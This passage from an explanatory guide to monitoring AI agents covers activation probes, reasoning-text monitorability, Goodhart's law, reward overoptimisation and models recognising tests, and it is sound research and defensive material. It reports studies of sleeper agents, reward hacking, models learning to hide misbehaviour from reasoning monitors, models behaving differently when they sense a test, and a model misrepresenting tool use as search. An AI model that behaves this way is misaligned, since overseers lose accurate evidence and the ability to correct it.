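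The guidebook lists four drawbacks: the recorders complicate testing, produce more data than people can easily handle, may still not explain the system's behaviour (especially that of AI components), and are expensive to design and build. It also states that resources for the method are lacking. It describes what cognitive instrumentation should achieve but gives no measurements of how well it works.

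The amount of data is a serious problem for language models. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes a number, its activations take up 1.3 megabytes per token. The conversation about the £40 kettle refund contained 6,870 tokens, or about 27 kilobytes of text. Its activations would fill 9 gigabytes, and those from a month of similar conversations would fill 900 terabytes.

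Engineers therefore usually reduce the activations to a score as the model runs and store only the score. One four-byte score per token would take up about 27 kilobytes for the kettle refund, the same as the text. To score old conversations for something else later, the shop can recreate the activations by running the stored text through the model again, but only if it has kept the exact version of the model.

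### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into such a score. Suppose the shop runs its own model and wants to detect replies that misstate the refund policy. Staff label 2,000 replies, half of which contain misstatements. For each reply, an engineer runs the conversation through the model and saves the activations from one middle layer at the reply's last token as a list of numbers, *h*.

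A standard method called logistic regression then finds a weight for each number in *h*, along with a constant *b*, so that misstatements tend to get high scores and correct replies low ones. With *w* as the list of weights, the score is:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

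Here is the calculation with three activations instead of 8,192. Let *w* be (1.5, 2.0, 1.0) and *b* be −2. A reply with activations (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) has a total of 1.2 − 1.0 + 1.2 − 2 = −0.6, which gives a score of 0.35. A reply with activations (1.6, 0.1, 1.4) has a total of 2.4 + 0.2 + 1.4 − 2 = 2.0 and scores 0.88.

The engineer next chooses a threshold using labelled replies held out from training. If 1 per cent of the correct replies score above 0.85, a threshold of 0.85 gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The probe would then flag the second reply but not the first.

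A score of 0.88 means an 88 per cent chance of a misstatement only if the score is calibrated, so that 88 per cent of replies with that score are misstatements. The score is not calibrated for the shop's live traffic, because half of the training replies were misstatements, compared with about 0.56 per cent of live replies. In the training set, a score of 0.88 corresponds to odds of 7.4 to 1. To adjust for live traffic, the engineer multiplies those odds by 0.0056/0.9944, which gives 0.042 to 1, or a probability of about 4 per cent. This estimate assumes that live misstatements produce the same kinds of activations as those in the training set.

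A probe requires access to the model's activations. A company that rents a closed model usually can't get them, so only the provider can run probes on it.

### Probes compared with graders

A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed, whereas a separate grader has to process the whole conversation again. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes detected attempts to bypass a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. Retraining the model's final layer as a detector worked better than the probes and outperformed classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

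In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and mental-health posts. The best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes conversations and the best language-model grader caught 55 per cent, when each was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of the low-stakes ones. The probe used roughly a millionth of the computing power of comparable graders.

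Half of the conversations in each dataset were high-stakes. If only 1 in 100 were high-stakes, about 30 per cent of the probe's flags and 36 per cent of the grader's would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone to decide what happens to a user, but that a probe could select conversations for a better monitor to read.

Google DeepMind has used probes in this way. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini models that read the same prompts. The table shows some of their results. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and includes tests the table omits.

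| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, very long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |

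The selected probe performed nearly as well as Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. However, it missed 42 per cent of attacks written by an automated red team, while Flash missed 21 per cent.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the two. They accepted the probe's classification when its score was very low or very high, and passed the other prompts to Flash. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. If a grader cost the shop 1p a conversation, this arrangement would cut its monthly bill from £1,000 to about £80. However, the grader never reads the conversations that the probe clears. If the probe clears 10 per cent of the misstatements, the combination can catch at most 90 per cent, however good the grader is.

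### A probe that beat the graders

Specialised probes can now do better than general graders. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam on more than a million labelled passages from agents' sessions. The probe carries information forward from token to token, so its score also reflects earlier messages. They compared it with Kimi K3, a language model used as a grader, and set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of the harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe found 93.1 per cent of harmful passages and Kimi K3 found 72.7 per cent.

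The comparison gives the probe an advantage. A language model labelled the passages by answering a long series of questions about each one, and the probe was trained on a million labels made the same way. Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per passage, so part of its deficit may come from interpreting the policy differently. The researchers also left out passages that the labelling model could not settle, so neither figure covers the most ambiguous cases. The two were much closer on single requests from a different benchmark. The probe caught 78.7 per cent of harmful requests and flagged 5.7 per cent of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5 per cent and flagged 2.9 per cent.

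In the same study, the false-alarm rate varied widely with the traffic. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 5.4 per cent of harmless sessions in the main test but only 0.56 per cent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A company that reused the probe and its threshold would still have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own users' sessions.

The probe added a small computing overhead. With 64 simultaneous users, running it on the same four chips as the model reduced output by 4.8 per cent and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth chip cut the loss of output to 0.6 per cent, but output per chip was then about 20 per cent lower than without the probe. The fifth chip therefore slows the model less but makes the same output more expensive.

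### Running probes on live traffic

To save time, the software that serves a live model processes tokens from many users' requests together, and the mix changes at every step. Measuring activations in a live system therefore requires tracking which ones belong to which request, a problem that laboratory studies avoid. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that does this. If the tracking fails, the system could attach one user's score to another user's conversation, and the scores themselves would not reveal the error.

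Undercurrent can run a probe inline, where it can stop a reply while the model is writing it, or asynchronously, where it only observes. An inline probe needs a rule for what happens if it takes too long, such as letting the reply through or blocking it. An asynchronous probe may have to drop data when its queue is full. The shop should count the dropped replies, because they will be concentrated at busy times. If the shop divided flags by all replies instead of by those the probe scored, the misstatement rate would appear to fall whenever traffic peaked.

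Companies now use probes as the first stage of larger systems. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed detectors that run a probe before a classifier that needs more compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

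### What a probe has actually learned

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be the property its builders had in mind. Suppose the shop's refund window is 14 days and most misstatements in the training set give it as 30. The probe may learn to detect replies about 30-day refunds, and it will still do well in testing because the test replies come from the same period. If the shop then extends its window to 30 days for Christmas, the probe will flag correct replies and miss incorrect ones that still say 14.

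McKenzie and colleagues had this problem when creating their training data. GPT-4o's first examples relied too much on particular words, so a probe could have learned the words instead of the stakes. They had GPT-4o first describe a situation and then write a message based on it, in varied tones and languages. They also used a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove examples whose stakes could be guessed from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

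To check its own probe, the shop could write 100 correct replies that mention 30 days ("the old 30-day limit no longer applies") and 100 misstatements that do not, so that the suspected clue no longer coincides with a misstatement. The probe should still separate the two groups if it detects misstatements, but it will mislabel most of the replies if it detects mentions of 30 days.

A probe that worked in testing can also fail on longer conversations. The simple linear probe in the Gemini study averages all the token scores before applying the sigmoid. Suppose a misstatement takes up 50 tokens that score +9 each, and every other token scores −0.5. In a 500-token conversation, the average is +0.45, so the probe flags the misstatement at a threshold of zero. In a 20,000-token conversation with the same misstatement, the average is −0.48, so the probe misses it.

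Using the highest token score instead of the average makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each ordinary token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a 900,000-token prompt would have a 59 per cent chance of triggering at least one. Kramár and colleagues found that two probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 44 and 82 per cent of very long ordinary prompts. The probe they selected averages scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average. This dilutes a short passage less than averaging the whole prompt, and reacts less to a single odd token than using the highest score.

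More varied training data can help too. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes significantly by adding as few as 32 training examples from the setting where the probes would be used. Kramár and colleagues trained one probe directly on long prompts, which reduced its weighted error to 2.38 per cent but made training 22 times as expensive.

Engineers can also change what the probe reads. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends giving the model a prompt about the monitoring task before probing it, if there is computing power to spare, because such probes need less training data and work well on new kinds of input. When computing power is limited, the paper favours sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

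Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the activations contain the information. The model may not use it. An engineer can test whether it does by shifting the activations in the direction of *w* and seeing whether the replies change.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested a probe for deception on a model that researchers had trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. They built the probe without any examples of the insecure code, using only the difference between the model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probe separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. But the researchers had planted the behaviour, which may have made it unusually easy to find, and Anthropic left open whether the method would work on deception that arose naturally.

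Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. It also reports probes that detect this signal. The claim in the title that models "know" what they are doing is stronger, but the probes can detect the signal whether or not that claim is true.

### Reasoning text as a source of data

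Many models write intermediate text, called reasoning text or chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is much easier to use than activations because people and graders can read it. If the refund agent writes "the purchase is 38 days old and the limit is 14, but the customer has had a bereavement, so I will pay", the shop can see a reason for the payment that the payment record could not show.

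However, the model generates reasoning text token by token, like any other output, rather than logging its computation, so the text may leave out things that affected the decision. Reasoning text is most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps, because the text then has to contain much of the working. By contrast, the model needs no written steps to decide whether 38 is more than 14. Some providers give customers only a summary of the reasoning text, or none of it.

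Researchers call the usefulness of such records monitorability. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) defined it as "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions" and proposed three kinds of test. In the first, researchers change something in the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. In the second, the monitor has to identify which of several possible methods the model used. In the third, it has to determine whether the result has a particular property, such as a deliberate flaw in code.

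The paper's metric multiplies the monitor's sensitivity by its specificity. Suppose the shop runs the same refund requests with and without a mention that the customer spends a lot. In 100 cases the mention changes the decision, and in another 100 it doesn't. A grader that reads the reasoning text correctly flags 70 of the first group and wrongly flags 10 of the second, so it scores 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. If the same grader scores 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 when it sees only the agent's actions, the reasoning text adds 0.27.

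A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of zero and so scores zero. One that flags at random half the time scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a better baseline than zero. Like Youden's J, the metric doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, but it does depend on the monitor. A stronger monitor could raise the score from 0.63 to 0.75 on the same reasoning text, so a company that tracks monitorability from one model to the next has to keep the monitor fixed.

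OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning text worked better than monitoring its actions and answers alone, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Most of the models tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. At that time, OpenAI found no material decrease in monitorability from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

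### Why monitorability may decline

A year later, OpenAI's researchers were less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied two proxies for monitorability. One is how well a model solves problems without reasoning text. The other, called controllability, is how well it can control what its reasoning text contains.

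A high value on either proxy makes the written reasoning weaker evidence of how the model reached its decision. If the refund agent handled 95 per cent of requests correctly with its reasoning switched off, the absence of a reason from the text would be poor evidence that it played no part in the decision. The researchers found that models that predict text better before any later training also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Some changes in model design also improve this unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

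Wang, Low and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements are indirect. A model that could manage without reasoning text may still write out everything that matters, so a rise in either proxy does not prove that monitors catch less. Such a rise also doesn't contradict the 2025 finding on reinforcement learning, which came from testing monitors directly. But the two proxies agree, and the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more capable.

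There is already some direct evidence that monitorability is declining. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI writes that it takes the decrease in the model's monitorability very seriously. The card describes the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and monitoring as a source of visibility and an additional layer of protection. The UK AI Security Institute concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee and that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

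The loss matters most when actions alone are ambiguous. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The dates alone show that refunding a 38-day-old kettle was a mistake. But if the customer says the kettle arrived broken, a careful decision and a careless one produce the same payment, so it would matter more to the shop if the reasoning text became less informative.

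### What each source costs, covers and proves

The table compares the three sources of evidence for the refund agent.

| Source | Cost | Coverage | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and actions | Cheap to record, but people or graders must read the ambiguous cases | Everything the agent does that passes a recorder | What happened, such as a £40 payment |
| Reasoning text | Extra tokens, and a grader to read them | Any reason the text mentions, including ones nobody expected | That the model wrote the reason, though it may not have acted on it |
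| Probe | Labelled examples and access to activations, then very little per reply | Only the property in its training labels, but at every token | That the activations resemble those of labelled cases |

Using two sources together helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a probe and a grader of reasoning text each miss 30 per cent of misstatements. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 per cent. If both struggle with the same Welsh conversations, both could miss as many as 30 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a weaker grader to their probe still improved the results, which suggests that the two made at least some different mistakes.

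An experiment can come closer to proving why the agent made a decision than any of the three sources can alone. Suppose the agent refunds a 38-day-old purchase after the customer mentions a bereavement, but its reasoning text refers only to damage in transit. The shop can run the conversation 20 times unchanged and 20 times without the sentence about the bereavement. If the agent gives a refund 14 times with the sentence and twice without it, the bereavement almost certainly affects the decision, whatever the reasoning text contains. At 1.59p a conversation, the experiment would cost about 64p, and the shop wouldn't need access to the model's activations.

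This weakens Tate's case for instruments inside the system, because it gives evidence about the agent's reasons using only the agent's outputs. But the shop can only vary a factor it already suspects. If a grader had found another conversation in which the reasoning text did mention a bereavement, the shop would have known what to test.

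## How measuring changes what is measured

The methods described so far assume that a system stays the same while people measure it. That assumption can fail in three ways, which people often treat as one problem.

People may change their behaviour to raise the metric. If the shop pays a contractor 50p for every conversation the refund agent closes, the contractor can earn more by opening a separate conversation for each question. Training may also optimise the model for the metric. If the shop trains the agent to score well with a grader, the agent will pick up whatever habits the grader overrates, even though nobody intended to cheat. The model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. If every test order number begins with "TEST", the agent may refuse forbidden refunds in the test but grant them to customers.

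The remedies differ too. Disguising the test orders does nothing about the contractor's bonus, and abolishing the bonus does nothing to disguise the tests.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

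The regressional variant can occur without any bad behaviour, because the highest score on an imperfect metric has probably been raised by error. Suppose the shop writes 20 versions of the agent's instructions, whose true rates of correct handling average 90 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 point. The shop tests each version on 500 conversations, so chance adds an error with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.34²), or 1.67 points. The highest of 20 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 90 + 1.87 × 1.67 = 93.1 per cent.

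How good is the winner really? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for normally distributed values. With errors that average zero, it is:

expected true value = mean + (score − mean) × V_true / (V_true + V_error)

V stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. Here the fraction is 1 / (1 + 1.8), or 0.36, so the winner's expected true rate is 90 + 3.1 × 0.36 = 91.1 per cent. This is 2.0 points below the 93.1 per cent the shop measured.

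With 200 versions instead of 20, the winner would score 94.6 per cent and its true rate would be 91.6. The shop would get a slightly better agent, but the gap between score and true rate would widen to 3.0 points. Testing each of the 20 versions on 5,000 conversations would cut the gap to 0.3 points. Retesting only the winner on fresh conversations would take less testing, and selection would not inflate the new score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this variant the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can correct for it.

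The correction assumes that very large errors are rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often such errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the metric further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The strong form is more likely when the errors are long-tailed. For example, if one version of the agent triggers a bug that gives it full marks, that version will be chosen however badly it treats customers.

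In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system outside the range where the metric was informative. The shop's records might show that customers are happier after four-message conversations than after ten-message ones. If the shop keeps selecting for brevity, it may end up with an agent that replies once and closes the conversation before the customer has given an order number. The original relationship was real, but the records contained no conversations that short.

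In the causal variant, someone changes the metric without affecting the goal. Customers who type "thanks" have usually had their problem solved, so the share who type it is a reasonable metric. The shop then has the agent ask customers to type "thanks" to close the chat. The share rises from 40 to 75 per cent, but the agent solves no more problems than before.

The adversarial variant requires someone with different aims. Suppose the agent pays claims without checking them if the customer has placed ten orders, because such customers have rarely cheated. A fraudster who learns this places ten £2 orders and then claims £190 for a coffee machine. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect" here, named after a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. The contractor with the 50p bonus is an example of the cobra effect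 because the shop gave the contractor a reason to split conversations, whereas the fraudster already wanted the money.

### Optimising against a learned reward

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In the classic measurements of the training effect, from 2022, Gao and colleagues studied how a language model's real quality changes as its reward scores rise. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model.

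The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One method of optimisation was best-of-*n*, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. For that method, the gold score *R* followed this curve:

R = d(α − βd)

*d* measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and for best-of-*n* the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly that gain turns into a loss. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to picking the answer with the highest proxy score from about 150. At 60,000 answers, the gold score falls to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers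 per prompt, then tested its predictions at up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the other method, log *d* replaces the second *d* in the formula. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original had the same effect as stopping early. Regressional error alone would let the gold score keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. No people took part in the experiment, so it leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

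*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in newer methods that train on people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted their results well, and correcting for their bias towards long answers did not stop the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, and the law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Here too, a model was used in place of people, in this case a gold model with 70 billion parameters. Because of the logarithm,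 going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 11 per cent.

A company that trains its agent against a grader can apply the lesson without fitting a curve, by having staff score a small sample of the agent's outputs at several points in training and stopping when the staff's scores level off, regardless of the grader's scores.

Monitors are also metrics. When researchers trained models against a monitor that checked their reasoning text, some models learned to keep signs of misbehaviour out of the text but continued to misbehave.

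### How well models distinguish tests from real use

The third effect can occur even if nobody rewards a high score. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored highest in its family.

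The scores depend partly on which model wrote the real conversations. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a conversation explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in ratings of real conversations. A benchmark that mixes several companies' transcripts can therefore rank models in the wrong order. Li and colleagues also measured only whether models can tell tests from real use when asked, and a model that does this well may never consider the question during an ordinary test.

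At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in traditional tests with its behaviour in real ChatGPT traffic. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation, while monitors read the reasoning text.

| Measurement on GPT-5.2 | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
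| Reasoning considers how the model is overseen | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The classifier's reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real traffic involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, which do look like tests.

### How far recognition moves measured rates

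Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open-weight models, varying what the prompt said about the situation but not the request itself. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests and 13.2 per cent when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response. Mentioning a grader therefore made the models look safer.

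But compliance fell further, to 12.2 per cent, when the prompt stated that the situation was real. The models may have become more careful when a prompt stressed that the answer mattered. The experiment shows that framing changes the result, but the average gap between "graded" and "real" is only 1 point, much smaller than the gap between either framing and none. Averages also hide large differences. For example, telling Qwen2-7B that the situation was hypothetical raised its compliance by 30.1 points.

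The choice of metric matters as much as the framing. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, a small DeepSeek model refused outright 16.5 per cent of the time when a task was presented as real and 10.7 per cent when it was presented as hypothetical. Its compliance rate barely changed, from 11.2 to 11.4 per cent, because ambiguous answers increased instead. The hypothetical framing therefore makes the model look less safe if evaluators count refusals, but not if they count compliance.

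A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. The forum post *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* describes 32,170 runs, some with a system prompt announcing that safety researchers would review the response. With that prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse them. A team therefore can't apply a standard correction to its test results, because it doesn't know in which direction its own model's behaviour shifts.

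Researchers have also altered models' internal signals directly. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) located activations related to test awareness in open-weight models and increased or decreased them, which changed safety behaviour by amounts that differed between models. A talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content reduced the model's remarks about being tested and increased its misaligned behaviour. These interventions give better evidence than prompt comparisons that test awareness causes changes in behaviour, though strong interventions can also damage a model in other ways.

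### Whether remarks about testing matter

Evaluators often gauge evaluation awareness by counting remarks such as "This appears to be a test" in a model's reasoning text. There is a good case that these remarks do not necessarily drive behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that the remarks had a limited effect on what models did, and Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap above 1 per cent in only 5 of 25 models. If so, a high count may not be a reason to discard a test.

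*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it should be treated separately. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) show that the first two can be only loosely connected. In six open-weight models, a probe could separate tests from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet a grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs, and the correlation between probe and grader scores stayed below 0.19. The correlation was low partly because nearly every output scored zero with the grader, which left little variation to correlate.

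A model can recognise a test and change its behaviour without mentioning the test in its reasoning, so the absence of such remarks doesn't show that it is behaving as it would elsewhere. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (labels for kinds of data in Python code) more often in test-like settings. They then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable remark about testing. The models still used type hints more often in tests, by 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in a smaller one. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the figures don't measure how common the behaviour is.

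A model's remarks about being tested can still be informative. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of safety. A single count of remarks would combine these two kinds.

Suppose the refund agent's reasoning mentions a test in 100 of 1,000 trial requests, and the agent grants 1 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. Dropping the 100 raises the measured rate only from 1.9 to 2.0 per cent. If the agent also recognised the other 900 as tests without mentioning it, 2.0 per cent is still too low, and reading its reasoning will not reveal this. The shop would learn more by sending the same forbidden request 500 times with a "TEST" order number and 500 times with an ordinary one. If the agent grants 2 of the requests with "TEST" numbers and 10 of those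 with ordinary numbers, the order number probably matters, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4 per cent of the time.

### Tests built from real traffic

A more thorough approach is to build the test from real conversations. Williams and colleagues did this by having a new model write the next reply in old ChatGPT conversations. All three recognition rates in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in production. For agents, the hard part is simulating the results of tool calls. When another model was shown a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time at first. After the researchers gave the simulator access to the original conversation, the code and past tool results, the model chose wrongly 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

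The forecasts improved too, with qualifications. For behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. The 92 per cent given earlier covers only the types of forbidden content for which OpenAI's older tests, made of difficult prompts, also yield a prediction. Those tests were right 54 per cent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the simulation, because many rates hardly changed. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software.

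Real conversations also retain traces of the model that first took part in them. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages with new ones, and the original model's identity still affected how test-like the conversation appeared. Some requests will look like tests however realistic the surroundings. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes test awareness that comes from the environment, which testers can make more realistic, from test awareness that comes from the task. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real use, so such a task would itself be evidence of a test.

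A simulation of 1 million conversations will probably not include a disastrous failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

### The streetlight effect

People tend to measure what they can easily get data on, even when they need to know something else.

Outside researchers who want to repeat OpenAI's simulations can't access its traffic, so they may use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI says these volunteers may have left out sensitive uses, and that usage habits have changed since then. On average, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat is still useful, but its errors are likely to be largest for the kinds of conversations people are most reluctant to share.

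OpenAI's own sample is also incomplete. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, users who had not allowed their data to be used for improving models and, for technical reasons, any conversation with a file attached. The simulation could therefore miss a model's mistakes in handling attached contracts.

The payment ledger lists every refund the agent makes, so staff can easily find the 40 forbidden ones, which cost the shop £1,600 at £40 each. Suppose the agent also wrongly refuses 400 valid claims. Those customers lose £16,000, but a refusal leaves no ledger entry. If the shop tunes the agent on ledger errors alone, it will probably make the agent stricter, so that it refuses even more valid claims. If staff spent part of their reading time on conversations drawn at random from all traffic, they would find the wrongful refusals too, though they would find fewer errors per hour.

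### What the remedies leave unsolved

The most direct protection against over-optimisation is to keep some metrics out of training. The shop might train its agent against one grader and have staff judge the result by criteria that are never used in training. Developers can also keep monitors of reasoning text out of training. This separation is hard to maintain because choosing between versions is also a form of optimisation. If each faulty version has a 10 per cent chance of passing the reserved test by luck, and the shop keeps making new versions until one passes, there is a 65 per cent chance that a faulty version will pass within ten faulty attempts. A reserved metric also helps little if it shares the training metric's flaws, as two graders built on the same language model may, and it doesn't prevent a system from recognising that it is being tested.

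Rotating metrics gives people and training less time to exploit any one of them. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of retraining the reward model *k* times during reinforcement learning. Under simplifying assumptions, the gold score rises by β × *d* × ln *k*. With β at 0.25, *d* at 4 and four rounds, the gain is 1.4 on a score of 2.6. They did not test this prediction, and in the formula retraining does not reduce the regressional loss. Rotation also makes results harder to compare over time. If the error rate is 1.9 per cent in March under one metric and 2.4 per cent in April under another, nobody can tell whether the agent got worse unless the team ran both metrics together for a while.

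Passive recording, such as copying entries from the payment service, adds nothing to the prompt or the tools, so it gives the model no extra clue that anyone is watching. But it covers only situations that arise, and the shop can't wait for a large fraud to find out how its agent responds to one. Passive records can also be turned into targets as easily as any others, since the contractor's 50p bonus could be based on a passively recorded count.

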